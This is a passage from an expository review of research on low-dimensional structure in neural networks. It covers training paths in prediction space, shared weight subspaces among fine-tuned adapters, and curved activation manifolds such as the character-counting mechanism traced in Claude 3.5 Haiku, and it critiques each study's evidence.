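*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from much of the same team, attributes the low dimension mainly to the data. Deep networks can fit almost any set of labels, so a lack of flexibility can't explain why their paths stay together. The team also trained linear models, which use only weighted sums of their inputs. These models couldn't fit the labels perfectly, but their paths covered a similar region, and a map built from them alone also represented the deep networks well.

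For linear regression, the mathematics is simple enough to follow. Let r be the list of a model's errors on the training examples. Each update changes it to

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\,r_t$$

where I is the identity matrix, α is the step size and K is a matrix that records how similar each pair of inputs is. Along each eigenvector of K, the error shrinks at its own fixed rate, which depends on the eigenvalue. Suppose α is 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. After ten updates, the model has removed 99.9 per cent of the error along the first direction, 40 per cent along the second, 5 per cent along the third and 0.5 per cent along the fourth. After a hundred, it has almost finished the second direction and removed 39 per cent of the error along the third. At any time, nearly all the movement is along one or two directions, in an order that the inputs determine.

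Real data often have eigenvalues that fall off quickly like this, as the 2025 analysis shows for images, text and bird recordings. The number of dimensions also depends on how widely the initial weights are scattered compared with the weights the model has to reach, and on the number of updates. Longer training gives the slow directions time to contribute. The resulting shape is a "hyper-ribbon", which is much narrower in each new dimension than in the one before. It has no single correct dimension, because the count depends on how small a width you ignore.

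The results for linear models make it hard to infer capabilities from the shape of a path. Linear models of raw pixels follow paths similar to those of good classifiers, even though they can classify very poorly. The one that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 29 per cent of new pictures correctly. Runs on a single dataset also can't show how one ability relates to another.

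### Other tasks and other models

To compare different abilities, researchers need a common space for networks with different output classes. A network trained to tell dogs from cats has no output for "lorry". *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks*, a companion study led by Rahul Ramesh, solves this with a method called imprinting. For each class in the new task, the team averages the network's last-layer activations over examples of that class and uses the average as the class's output weights. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10's animals or only on its vehicles, for example, can then give probabilities for all ten classes.

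The team trained networks on six parts of ImageNet, five times each, and mapped them to the complete set of classes. Three dimensions preserved 80 per cent of the structure among 2,430 points, but 600 of these points were averages of the other snapshots, which probably made the set look a little tidier. The relations between tasks partly matched WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so tasks with related categories tended to be close together.

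Training on one task also led to a surprising amount of progress on tasks that seemed unrelated, especially if the training task had varied classes. This suggests one concrete reason why abilities improve together, which is that a network can reuse features it learned for one purpose. That explanation is more plausible for photographs, which all contain edges and textures, than for abilities as different as translation and chess. Imprinting also gives each network labelled examples of the new task, so the results show what a network can do with that help, not what it does by default.

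Different training methods produced models with similar predictions but took different paths to reach them. In episodic meta-learning, a network practises on a series of small tasks, each with only a few classes. Its path could be about forty times as long as that of ordinary training, yet it ended at a similar model. Methods that use few labels or none stayed much closer to the ordinary path.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) extends the idea to language models. It gives each model one coordinate per text in a shared set, equal to the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text. Because each coordinate covers a whole text, models that divide words into tokens differently can be placed on the same map. The map contains less information than a full prediction space, since it records only the probability each model assigned to the actual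 text and not how it ranked the alternatives. Two models with the same coordinates can therefore still write very different things. Many public language models are modified copies of the same few originals, so tight clusters on a map like this may only show a common ancestor.

### Concept space and hidden capabilities

Prediction space has too many axes to interpret individually. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues instead chose axes with an obvious meaning. They trained small image generators on artificial pictures of circles and measured whether the output had the requested colour and size. The training data included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. A model that had learned colour and size separately should be able to combine them when asked for a small blue circle.

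The outputs first moved towards one of the combinations in the training data, then turned sharply towards small blue circles, the combination missing from it. The model learned a property sooner if changing it made a bigger difference to the pictures, which the team called a stronger concept signal. The researchers could change which property the model learned first by making the colours more or less distinct.

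The path can bend simply because the network learns one concept faster than another. Suppose the errors in colour and size both shrink exponentially, but colour improves ten times as fast. By the time colour is 95 per cent correct, size is only 26 per cent correct, so the path runs almost along the colour axis before turning towards size. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, a later theoretical paper by Yang, Park and colleagues, derives the learning order and the initial detour for a simplified network that learns to copy points from several clusters.

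At the turn, the model still failed when the researchers asked for a small blue circle, but it could produce one if they changed its activations or exaggerated the request for blue. It had acquired the capability before ordinary prompts could bring it out. This is strong evidence of a gap between capability and behaviour, because the model itself generated the picture. The setting was very simple, though, and the researchers knew in advance which properties to look for, whereas nobody has a complete list of such properties for a large language model.

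### Does a change in geometry precede a new ability?

If a recognizable change in a network's activations always came before a new ability, developers could watch for it and prepare. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for such a warning sign. Billa trained small transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, ranging from copying strings of digits to multiplication. A model counted as having acquired a task once it got at least half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row.

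At each checkpoint, Billa collected the final layer's activations on 200 examples of a task and calculated RankMe, a measure related to effective rank that estimates how many directions the activations use. For every task and model size, RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. For the "hard" tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) at the middle difficulty level, the low point came before the ability appeared in 100 per cent of cases across all six sizes. In a separate check in the appendix, the rate was 89 per cent for two of the sizes.

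The success rate means very little, because the drop happened early for every task and Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by how early the models learned them. Any event near the start of training will precede tasks the models learn late. In these runs, for example, the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) warmed up until step 1,000. At the middle difficulty level, no model learned a hard task before step 2,600, so the end of the warm-up would also have had a success rate of 100 per cent.

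A useful warning sign must also be absent when no ability is coming. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, but its activations for multiplication collapsed like all the others. Billa left this case out of the success rate because there was no acquisition to time. RankMe also did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first, which is what a developer would most want to know. The learning coefficient from singular learning theory was no better. It peaked at about step 400 and then declined, with no distinct event before a new ability appeared.

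Billa also tested whether the activations contained the answers before the model could give them, by training a *linear probe*, a linear readout of the activations, to predict each correct output token. Just before the smallest model acquired one-digit by two-digit multiplication, the probe predicted about 76 per cent of the tokens correctly, while the model got 44 per cent of the answers right. But the model had to get every digit of an answer right, and 0.76³ is about 0.44. For three-digit answers, a model that predicted each digit as accurately as the probe would therefore show the same gap.

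Copying five digits gives better evidence. The probe got 81 per cent of the digits right, so about 35 per cent of its complete answers would be right if errors were independent, but the model got none right. Even this doesn't show that the model could use the information because, as Billa points out, a probe can learn part of a task by itself. On comparing numbers, the probe did well even when the model's weights were random. Park and colleagues' interventions are more convincing because they made the model produce the output.

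The collapse also occurred in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Seven ordinary benchmarks showed no warning, which Billa attributes to the benchmarks being easy for these models. Billa then screened seven more and found one, on logical deduction, that the 2.8-billion-weight model learned late. The model's activations collapsed by step 32 and recovered by about step 1,000. It still got nothing right at step 10,000, but scored 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. Billa reports a warning of about 49,000 steps, but this rests on a single task chosen because the model learned it late, so it has the same weakness as the small-model results.

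Billa also found a pattern that doesn't depend on this timing. For modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), RankMe fell to about 2.0 at every model size. Earlier research had found that networks can do this kind of arithmetic by representing numbers as positions on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and Billa suggests that the low point reflects this structure. But the activations reached the low point thousands of steps before most of the models could do the harder versions of the task, so it may have a different cause.

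Billa also tried to test whether the collapse helps the model learn by freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. With one random seed, the model learned three-digit addition 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen. With a different seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment does not reliably show cause.

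## Comparing the weights of trained networks

Networks that follow the same path in prediction space can still have very different weights. To see whether trained networks also share a part of weight space, researchers have restricted training to a few directions, tested points between trained models, and run PCA on the weights of hundreds of models. However, most of the striking results come from models that started with the same weights.

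### Training with only a few adjustable numbers

Chunyuan Li and colleagues asked in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) how many numbers training really has to adjust. They took a network's n random initial weights, θ₀, and picked k random directions in weight space. Training could then move the weights only along those directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here P is a fixed table of random numbers with n rows and k columns, and z is the list of k numbers that training adjusts. All n weights still change, but only in k independent ways. The team raised k until the network reached 90 per cent of its usual accuracy. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights, trained to classify handwritten digits, reached that level when k was only about 750.

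The team called this number the intrinsic dimension of the task. The name is confusing because the number is roughly the count of weights minus the dimension of the solution set, not the dimension of the set itself. Suppose a network has three weights and its solutions form a straight line. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss the solutions, but a random plane will almost certainly cross them. Training therefore needs two directions, the three dimensions of the space minus the one dimension of the solution set. By the same reasoning, a network that needs only 750 directions out of 199,210 has a set of good solutions with roughly 198,460 dimensions. The experiment shows that good weight settings are easy to find, and it gives no reason to think that they lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

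Pretrained models need even fewer directions. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. By adjusting 200 numbers, they reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. But about two thirds of the sentence pairs in this test mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" would already get most of the way to that score. RoBERTa's knowledge of English was also already in its initial weights, so the count of 200 measures how much adjustment the model needs to apply that knowledge to a new task.

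The 40 numbers that Pope cites come from a different procedure. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021), Tao Li and colleagues first trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, saved the weights along the path, and used PCA to find the path's 40 leading directions. They then trained again within those directions and reached nearly the same accuracy. But the directions themselves contain a lot of information from the first run, since 40 directions in a space of 30 million weights amount to 1.2 billion numbers. A single path also needs few directions to describe it. By Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula, even a random walk has more than 98 per cent of its variance in its first 40 components. The result is therefore weak support for Pope's claim that learning leaves little room for minds to vary. Once a network has been trained, 40 numbers are enough to reach a similar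 one, but a network trained from other initial weights might need 40 different directions.

### Regions between fine-tuned models

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Gueta and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset formed a tight cluster in weight space, and models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same kind of task formed a looser one. Points between the models, which had not themselves been reached by training, often performed as well as the fine-tuned models or better, including on tasks that none of those models had been fine-tuned on.

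The space between the models contained working networks, which is better evidence for a continuous region than clustering alone. This evidence is about fine-tuning in particular, because all the models began as copies of one pretrained network and fine-tuning moved them only a short distance from it.

Networks with different initial weights usually can't be combined by averaging their weights, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and adds up their outputs. Each neuron multiplies the input by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of its input. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order has incoming weights of −1 and 1 and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged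 network outputs zero for every input.

The remedy is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before comparing them. According to Han and colleagues, Entezari and others (2022) found that, after accounting for permutations, networks from separate training runs lie in the same basin, a connected region of low error. Git Re-Basin (2023) finds suitable orderings in practice and uses them to merge separately trained models. Later researchers extended the approach to transformers. Independently trained networks may therefore be much more alike than their raw coordinates suggest, but plain weight-space distance or PCA won't show it. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid the problem because their neurons normally stay in the same order.

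### The universal subspace hypothesis

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture tend to end up using the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their initial weights or training data. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

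An adapter is a small addition to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, and BA has a rank of at most 16.

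To look for shared directions in the Mistral adapters, the team took one layer at a time and collected the 16 vectors that make up A in each of the 500 adapters, for a total of 8,000 vectors. They subtracted the average vector from each, ran PCA and kept the leading directions, then did the same for B. In every layer, most of the information was in 16 directions or fewer. To test whether these directions were sufficient, the team *projected* other adapters onto them, replacing each vector with the nearest one that the shared directions can produce.

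The table gives results for models that were not used to find the directions. The Mistral scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers, and the other two rows give the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Models | Initial weights | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | Same base model | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers | Probably shared in many cases | 91.3 | 87.8 |
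| ResNet-50 image classifiers | Separate random weights | 81.0 | 77.9 |

Kaushik and colleagues also used shared directions to learn new tasks. They took the directions from only four or five vision transformers that had already learned related tasks, whereas the 2018 experiments used random directions. They then trained about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 90.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 98.8 to 90.1 per cent on pictures of flowers.

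### Low rank and shared starting points

The low rank of each adapter doesn't explain why the 500 adapters share directions. Each one spans few directions by construction, but if they had nothing in common, their 8,000 vectors together could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the space.

A common starting point might explain the shared directions. In standard LoRA training, B begins at zero and A begins with random values. If every run used the same random values and training changed A only slightly, the A matrices would share 16 directions that came from the starting values rather than from training. This is possible because one research group trained all 500 adapters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The score on unseen tasks was 55.8 with directions from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, and 71.9 with 250. Shared random values would show up in 50 adapters almost as clearly as in 450. The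 rise suggests that the directions depend on the tasks, and that a larger collection is more likely to include tasks similar to the new ones.

An adapter's factors A and B aren't unique, because many different pairs have the same product BA. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the factors as stored, and that analyzing the product instead would avoid this problem.

For complete models, shared ancestry is a bigger concern. All the LLaMA3-8B models descend from Meta's pretrained network. Many of the vision transformers have names that include "vit-base-patch16-224", which is also the name of a public pretrained model, and many of the 177 GPT-2 models in the study come from a single user's series. The collections cover varied subjects, from medical images to satellite data, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the initial weights differ.

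Shared pretraining can also make projection look more successful than it is. The method subtracts an average before it looks for directions and adds it back when it rebuilds a model. In the version that compresses both the rows and the columns of each matrix, this is the full average of all the models' matrices. If the models are copies of one pretrained network with small changes, their average will be very close to that network. A rebuilt model then has nearly everything from pretraining before any shared direction is added. The vision transformers also kept their own first and last layers. The most informative baseline would be the average with no directions added.

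The team compared the leading directions of the Mistral adapters with some of the leftover ones, which performed far worse. This is a reasonable control for whether the leading directions matter more, but it doesn't measure how well Mistral would do on these tasks without an adapter. They also plotted the variance along each direction against what unrelated models would produce, and the real variance was much more concentrated. They acknowledge that their mathematical analysis shows when a shared subspace can be estimated from enough models, but doesn't prove that such a subspace exists.

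### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 classifiers provide the strongest evidence against the objection about ancestry, because they started from separate random weights and were trained on very different sets of images, including faces, medical scans, house numbers, and plants and animals. For each test, the team found the shared directions without using the model they were going to rebuild.

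These networks share less than the word "universal" suggests. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the team treated each small filter as a separate point. A three-by-three filter has nine numbers, so they ran PCA in nine dimensions. Most of ResNet-50's convolutional layers have one-by-one filters, each a single number, so this method can't compress them.

Within those nine dimensions, separately trained networks evidently learn filters with similar shapes. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million three-by-three filters. When the team kept enough directions to preserve 80 per cent of the variance, the rebuilt networks used 2.10 million coefficients, or fewer than two per filter. If all nine directions had equal variance, each would hold 11 per cent, and preserving 80 per cent would take eight coefficients per filter.

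Neuron permutations don't affect this result, because the nine positions in a filter correspond to positions in the picture and mean the same thing in every network. For the same reason, the result doesn't show which filters connect to which, and much of a network's ability must depend on those connections. In a transformer's weight matrices, by contrast, each entry in a row belongs to one input neuron. Two independently trained transformers have their neurons in different orders, so their rows would be scrambled relative to each other even if the networks computed the same function.

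The team also tried 20 networks that generate three-dimensional shapes, each trained from scratch on a single shape. This time they included the model to be rebuilt when computing the directions, and kept enough directions to retain 95 per cent of the variance. Rebuilding the models raised the average distance between the generated shapes and the true ones from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. This is weak evidence for a small shared subspace, because any set of models will reach a variance threshold if you keep enough directions.

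### Shared directions without similar models

In this research, the 16 directions of a "16-dimensional subspace" describe the rows of a matrix, and each row has its own 16 coefficients. A matrix with 768 rows would therefore have 12,288 coefficients if only its rows were compressed. A network has many such matrices, so locating a model takes far more than 16 numbers.

Suppose two models each have a weight matrix with two rows. The rows are (1, 2) and (0, 0) in the first model, and (0, 0) and (1, 2) in the second. Every row lies along one direction, so PCA on the rows finds a one-dimensional subspace that contains all the rows of both models. But as vectors in weight space, the models are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), which are at right angles.

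This explains how adapters for different skills can share some directions by one measure but almost none by another. In *PRISM*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a robot-control model, one for each family of skills, such as opening doors, turning knobs or pressing buttons. They treated each adapter's complete change to the weights as a point. The participation ratio of these points was 5.59 for six skills and 10.78 for eleven, almost the maximum in both cases, so each new skill added nearly one new direction.

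Tao and colleagues measured how closely two skills' changes align using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It was between 0.05 and 0.16 among the five skills that involve handling objects, and never exceeded 0.043 between these skills and navigation, in which the robot moves its base. A separately trained set of adapters gave similar values, so the pattern isn't an accident of one run. Adapters for three tasks within one skill, picking up and placing objects, were far more alike, although this comparison is limited by the small number of tasks. A single direction accounted for 94.8 per cent of their combined size, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 if the changes are equally large.

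Training may also have exaggerated the separation between skills. The skill adapters were trained together with parts of the model that all the skills used, including its vision system. Those shared parts could have learned whatever the skills had in common, leaving only the differences for the adapters to learn.

Longer tasks reused the skill directions. When the team trained a new adapter on tasks that combine several skills, about 56 per cent of its squared size lay in the space spanned by the six skill adapters. For randomly rotated versions of the skill adapters, the figure was zero to three decimal places. This is a weak control, because six random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given adapter. An adapter for an unrelated robot task would be a fairer comparison. Still, 56 per cent is a lot for six directions, and hard to explain unless the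 longer tasks need some of the same weight changes as the separate skills.

### Clusters of skills in a language model

*LatentSkill* (2026) finds clusters among adapters for a language model, but they are much closer together. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another, generates each adapter in one step from a written description of a skill, instead of through ordinary training. Five of the skills were for household tasks in a text-based game and three were for answering questions with a search tool.

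The average cosine similarity was 0.982 between skills in the same domain and 0.910 between skills in different domains, corresponding to angles of about 11 and 24 degrees. Even skills from different domains point in nearly the same direction, probably because one hypernetwork produced every adapter and gives them all a large common component. Apart from that component, the domains are more clearly separated, since adapters in different domains are on average a little over twice as far apart as adapters in the same domain. But eight skills provide only 13 pairs within a domain and 15 across domains, and the pairs are not independent of one another.

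Further training on examples of successful behaviour reduced the distance between the two clusters by 20.6 per cent. For skills outside the training tasks, similarity within a domain was 0.966 for finance, 0.968 for writing and 0.783 for code, each higher than the corresponding similarity across domains. But the code figure was well below the 0.910 between household and search skills, so no fixed level of similarity marks a domain.

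The clusters may partly reflect the wording of the descriptions. Skills in the same domain can share whole passages of general advice, and similar text will tend to produce similar adapters. The hypernetwork seems to respond to more than formatting, because removing formatting from the descriptions did not affect success in the household game. Paraphrasing them lowered success from 74.3 to 67.9 per cent.

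### Do similar weights mean similar behaviour?

*LatentSkill* also shows that cosine similarity can be a poor predictor of behaviour. It multiplied the generated adapters by numbers from 0 to 1.2, which moves the model along a straight line in weight space. On the household tasks, the model succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time without an adapter, 74.3 per cent with the adapter at 0.6 of its strength, and 22.9 per cent at 1.2. The last two adapters point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but compared with no adapter, the first raised the success rate and the second lowered it.

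Adding two adapters together can go wrong for a related reason. One experiment combined an adapter for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking up and placing objects, and tested the result on 31 lamp tasks. The lamp adapter alone succeeded on 21, and the plain sum of the two on 20. The descriptions of the two skills contained the same general advice, so the sum applied it twice. When the descriptions were split into parts and the shared parts included only once, the model succeeded on 25. These numbers are small, but they suggest that directions for skills can be combined only by accounting for what they have in common.

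Ordinary distance between weights is also unreliable. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent and colleagues (2025) studied *hyper-representations*, which are compressed descriptions of networks learned from their weights. They trained a system to rebuild a network's weights from such a description as accurately as possible. The rebuilt weights were close to the originals, but the networks performed noticeably worse. Adding a penalty for differences between the original and rebuilt networks' outputs improved the results. Small errors in some directions evidently do a lot of damage, while large moves along a set of equivalent solutions do none. A useful measure of distance between models therefore has to take their outputs into account.

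## Curved structures inside a single model, and what they do

Comparing weights can show how trained networks differ, but not how any of them produces an answer. To study that, researchers examine activation space, where each token a model processes gives a point at each layer. They record the points for many inputs, look for a shape, and then change the activations to see whether the output changes. This work provides the most detailed evidence that low-dimensional curves play a role in a model's computation, although nearly all of it concerns simple quantities such as dates, counts and averages.

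### Directions and circles

Researchers have often assumed that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen".

The *linear representation hypothesis* extends this idea to language models. In its original form, it treats each activation x as a sum

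$$x = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3 + \dots$$

where each v is a fixed direction that belongs to one concept, or *feature*, and each a is a number that gives the feature's strength. For any one token, most of the a's are zero. A model can therefore have many more features than dimensions, because directions that are only roughly at right angles don't interfere much when few of them are active at once.

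In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found concepts that don't fit on a line. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Latitude and longitude also need two dimensions but could be two separate features, so the team used a stricter test than the number of dimensions. Under this test, two coordinates count as separate features if they are statistically independent or never active together. The coordinates of a unit circle meet neither condition. If one is 1, the other must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

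A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. If each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, adding three days means turning by three sevenths, which takes Saturday to Tuesday with no special rule for the end of the week. To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues asked them which day comes a given number of days after another, and asked the same kind of question about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

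The team then located the circle in the activations for the starting day, moved the point to a different day's position, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the complete activation from a question about the other day. The circle therefore holds nearly all the information about the starting day that the models use. When the team also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. These experiments show where the starting day is stored, but not whether the models add the interval by rotating, as some small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

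In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday's, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday's. At least some positions between the days therefore have the meaning you would expect, which is evidence for a continuous circle rather than just seven points at the corners of a heptagon.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Many emails, scanned articles and computer programs have lines of limited length, so a model that predicts them has to predict where each line ends. To do this, it has to count characters, but the tokens it receives don't indicate how many characters they contain. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model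 predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

The model first has to represent the count of 42. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional, but six dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variance in the averages.

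The model builds this curve with *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives an earlier token more weight when a vector calculated from that token points in nearly the same direction as one calculated from the current token. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the lines have different directions and the heads respond to different ranges, so their sum is curved. Heads in the next layer make the estimate more accurate.

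The model also needs the line width, which it stores at each line break as the length of the line that just ended. The widths lie along a separate curve. "Boundary heads" rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. When the current line is nearly full, these heads attend strongly to the previous line break, and this attention signals that the edge is close.

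A simplified version shows why the same rotation works for every width. Suppose counts and widths both lie on a circle, with two degrees for each character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If a head turns the counts forward by 16 degrees, the two vectors line up and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For a width of 100, the same head gives a cosine of 1 at a count of 92, because eight characters are left in both cases.

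A single boundary head isn't precise enough. For example, one gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. Their summed output is a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions.

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. About nine tenths of the way through the model, these two quantities lie on gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular parts of activation space. Adding them is like plotting a point with the remaining space on one axis and the word length on the other. All the cases that need a line break are on one side of the diagonal, so a flat boundary can separate them from the rest. Manifold capacity theory assumes this kind of readout. When the team tested such a boundary on pairs of positions in real text, one just before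 a line break and one elsewhere, the position before the break received the higher score 91 per cent of the time.

### Why the counts lie on a curve

The model could have given each of the 150 counts its own direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. It could also have placed them along a single straight line, but then either a count of 150 would need a vector 150 times as long as a count of 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Networks also rescale their activations between steps, which removes much of the information in a vector's length.

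A straight line would also make it hard to detect the edge, because matching two points on one line amounts to multiplying them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while a count of 60 and a width of 100 give 6,000, even though the first line of text has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

The circle in the simplified example solves these problems but isn't very sharp. At a count of 30 and a width of 50, the match is still 0.91. Suppose the model adds a second circle, with ten degrees for each character, and shrinks both so that the vectors keep a length of one. The match at a count of 30 drops to 0.21, and neighbouring counts are 3.6 times as far apart as on the single circle. The two circles together take four dimensions instead of 150. The second circle adds ripples to the curve, and these bends separate nearby counts.

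The second circle turns ten degrees per character, so it completes a full turn after 36 characters and the match rises again to 0.65 at that distance. Gurnee and colleagues found fainter rebounds like this one in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call them "ringing". In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the points formed a similar rippled curve.

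### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from the activations in an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average vectors for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

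They then used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that count from the previous line break also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line length, these heads shifted some of their attention to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tested had a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and insertions that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to do more damage. This is strong evidence for the account, because it predicted a failure that the model's ordinary behaviour gave no reason to expect.

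### Steering along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues could tell whether an intervention worked by checking for a line break. Wurgaft and colleagues instead evaluated their steering experiments by the whole pattern of probabilities in the output. They fit one curve, the activation manifold, to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and another, the behaviour manifold, to its answers.

For the activation manifold, they reduced the activations at one late layer to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged the results for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages in their known order. For the behaviour manifold, they averaged the model's output probabilities for each correct answer, took square roots, and drew a curve through those points in the same order. The table gives the correlation between distances along the behaviour manifold and distances in activation space, measured either along the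 activation manifold or in a straight line. The last two columns give the average Bhattacharyya distance between the outputs and the behaviour manifold during steering.

| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Straying on a curved path | Straying on a straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
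| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The high correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look, because both curves pass through the same concepts in an order the researchers chose. If neighbouring letters are about equally far apart on each curve, the distance from C to Q will be about 14 steps on both, whatever shape the curves have. Joining even randomly placed points in the same order in both spaces can give a high correlation.

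The steering results are better evidence. Straight paths produce jumps between non-neighbouring days, which suggests that the curve bends out of the plane, as the curve of line counts does. On a flat circle, such jumps would be surprising, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday.

The curved path has an advantage by design, since it passes through the average activations for the days in between. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the behaviour manifold, without requiring the activations to stay near the activation manifold. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the curved path with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24, so the two curves correspond less closely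 than one would expect from the correlation of 0.999.

The method also worked on a two-dimensional surface. The team assigned unrelated words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model long sequences of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its coordinates changed the row with little effect on the column. The correlation of 0.99 reported for the video model of a car is much weaker evidence, because the team calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from the activations themselves. The predicted pictures are a more independent check, and they were clearer on the curved path.

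### Beliefs about a series of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a prediction with two properties that steering could change. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, a list of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. The team calls the model's predicted distribution its "belief" about the data.

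The activations for lists with different averages lay along one curve, and the activations for lists with different standard deviations (a measure of spread) lay along another, roughly at right angles to the first. When the average of the incoming numbers suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the average of the model's predictions followed quickly. The spread of those predictions grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value.

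The team then tried to steer the predictions from an average of 300 to an average of 500, while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The average alone can't show whether this worked. For example, an equal mixture of numbers around 300 and numbers around 700 also has an average of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224. Steering in a straight line reached an average of 500 but made the standard deviation much larger, while steering along the curve kept it close to 100.

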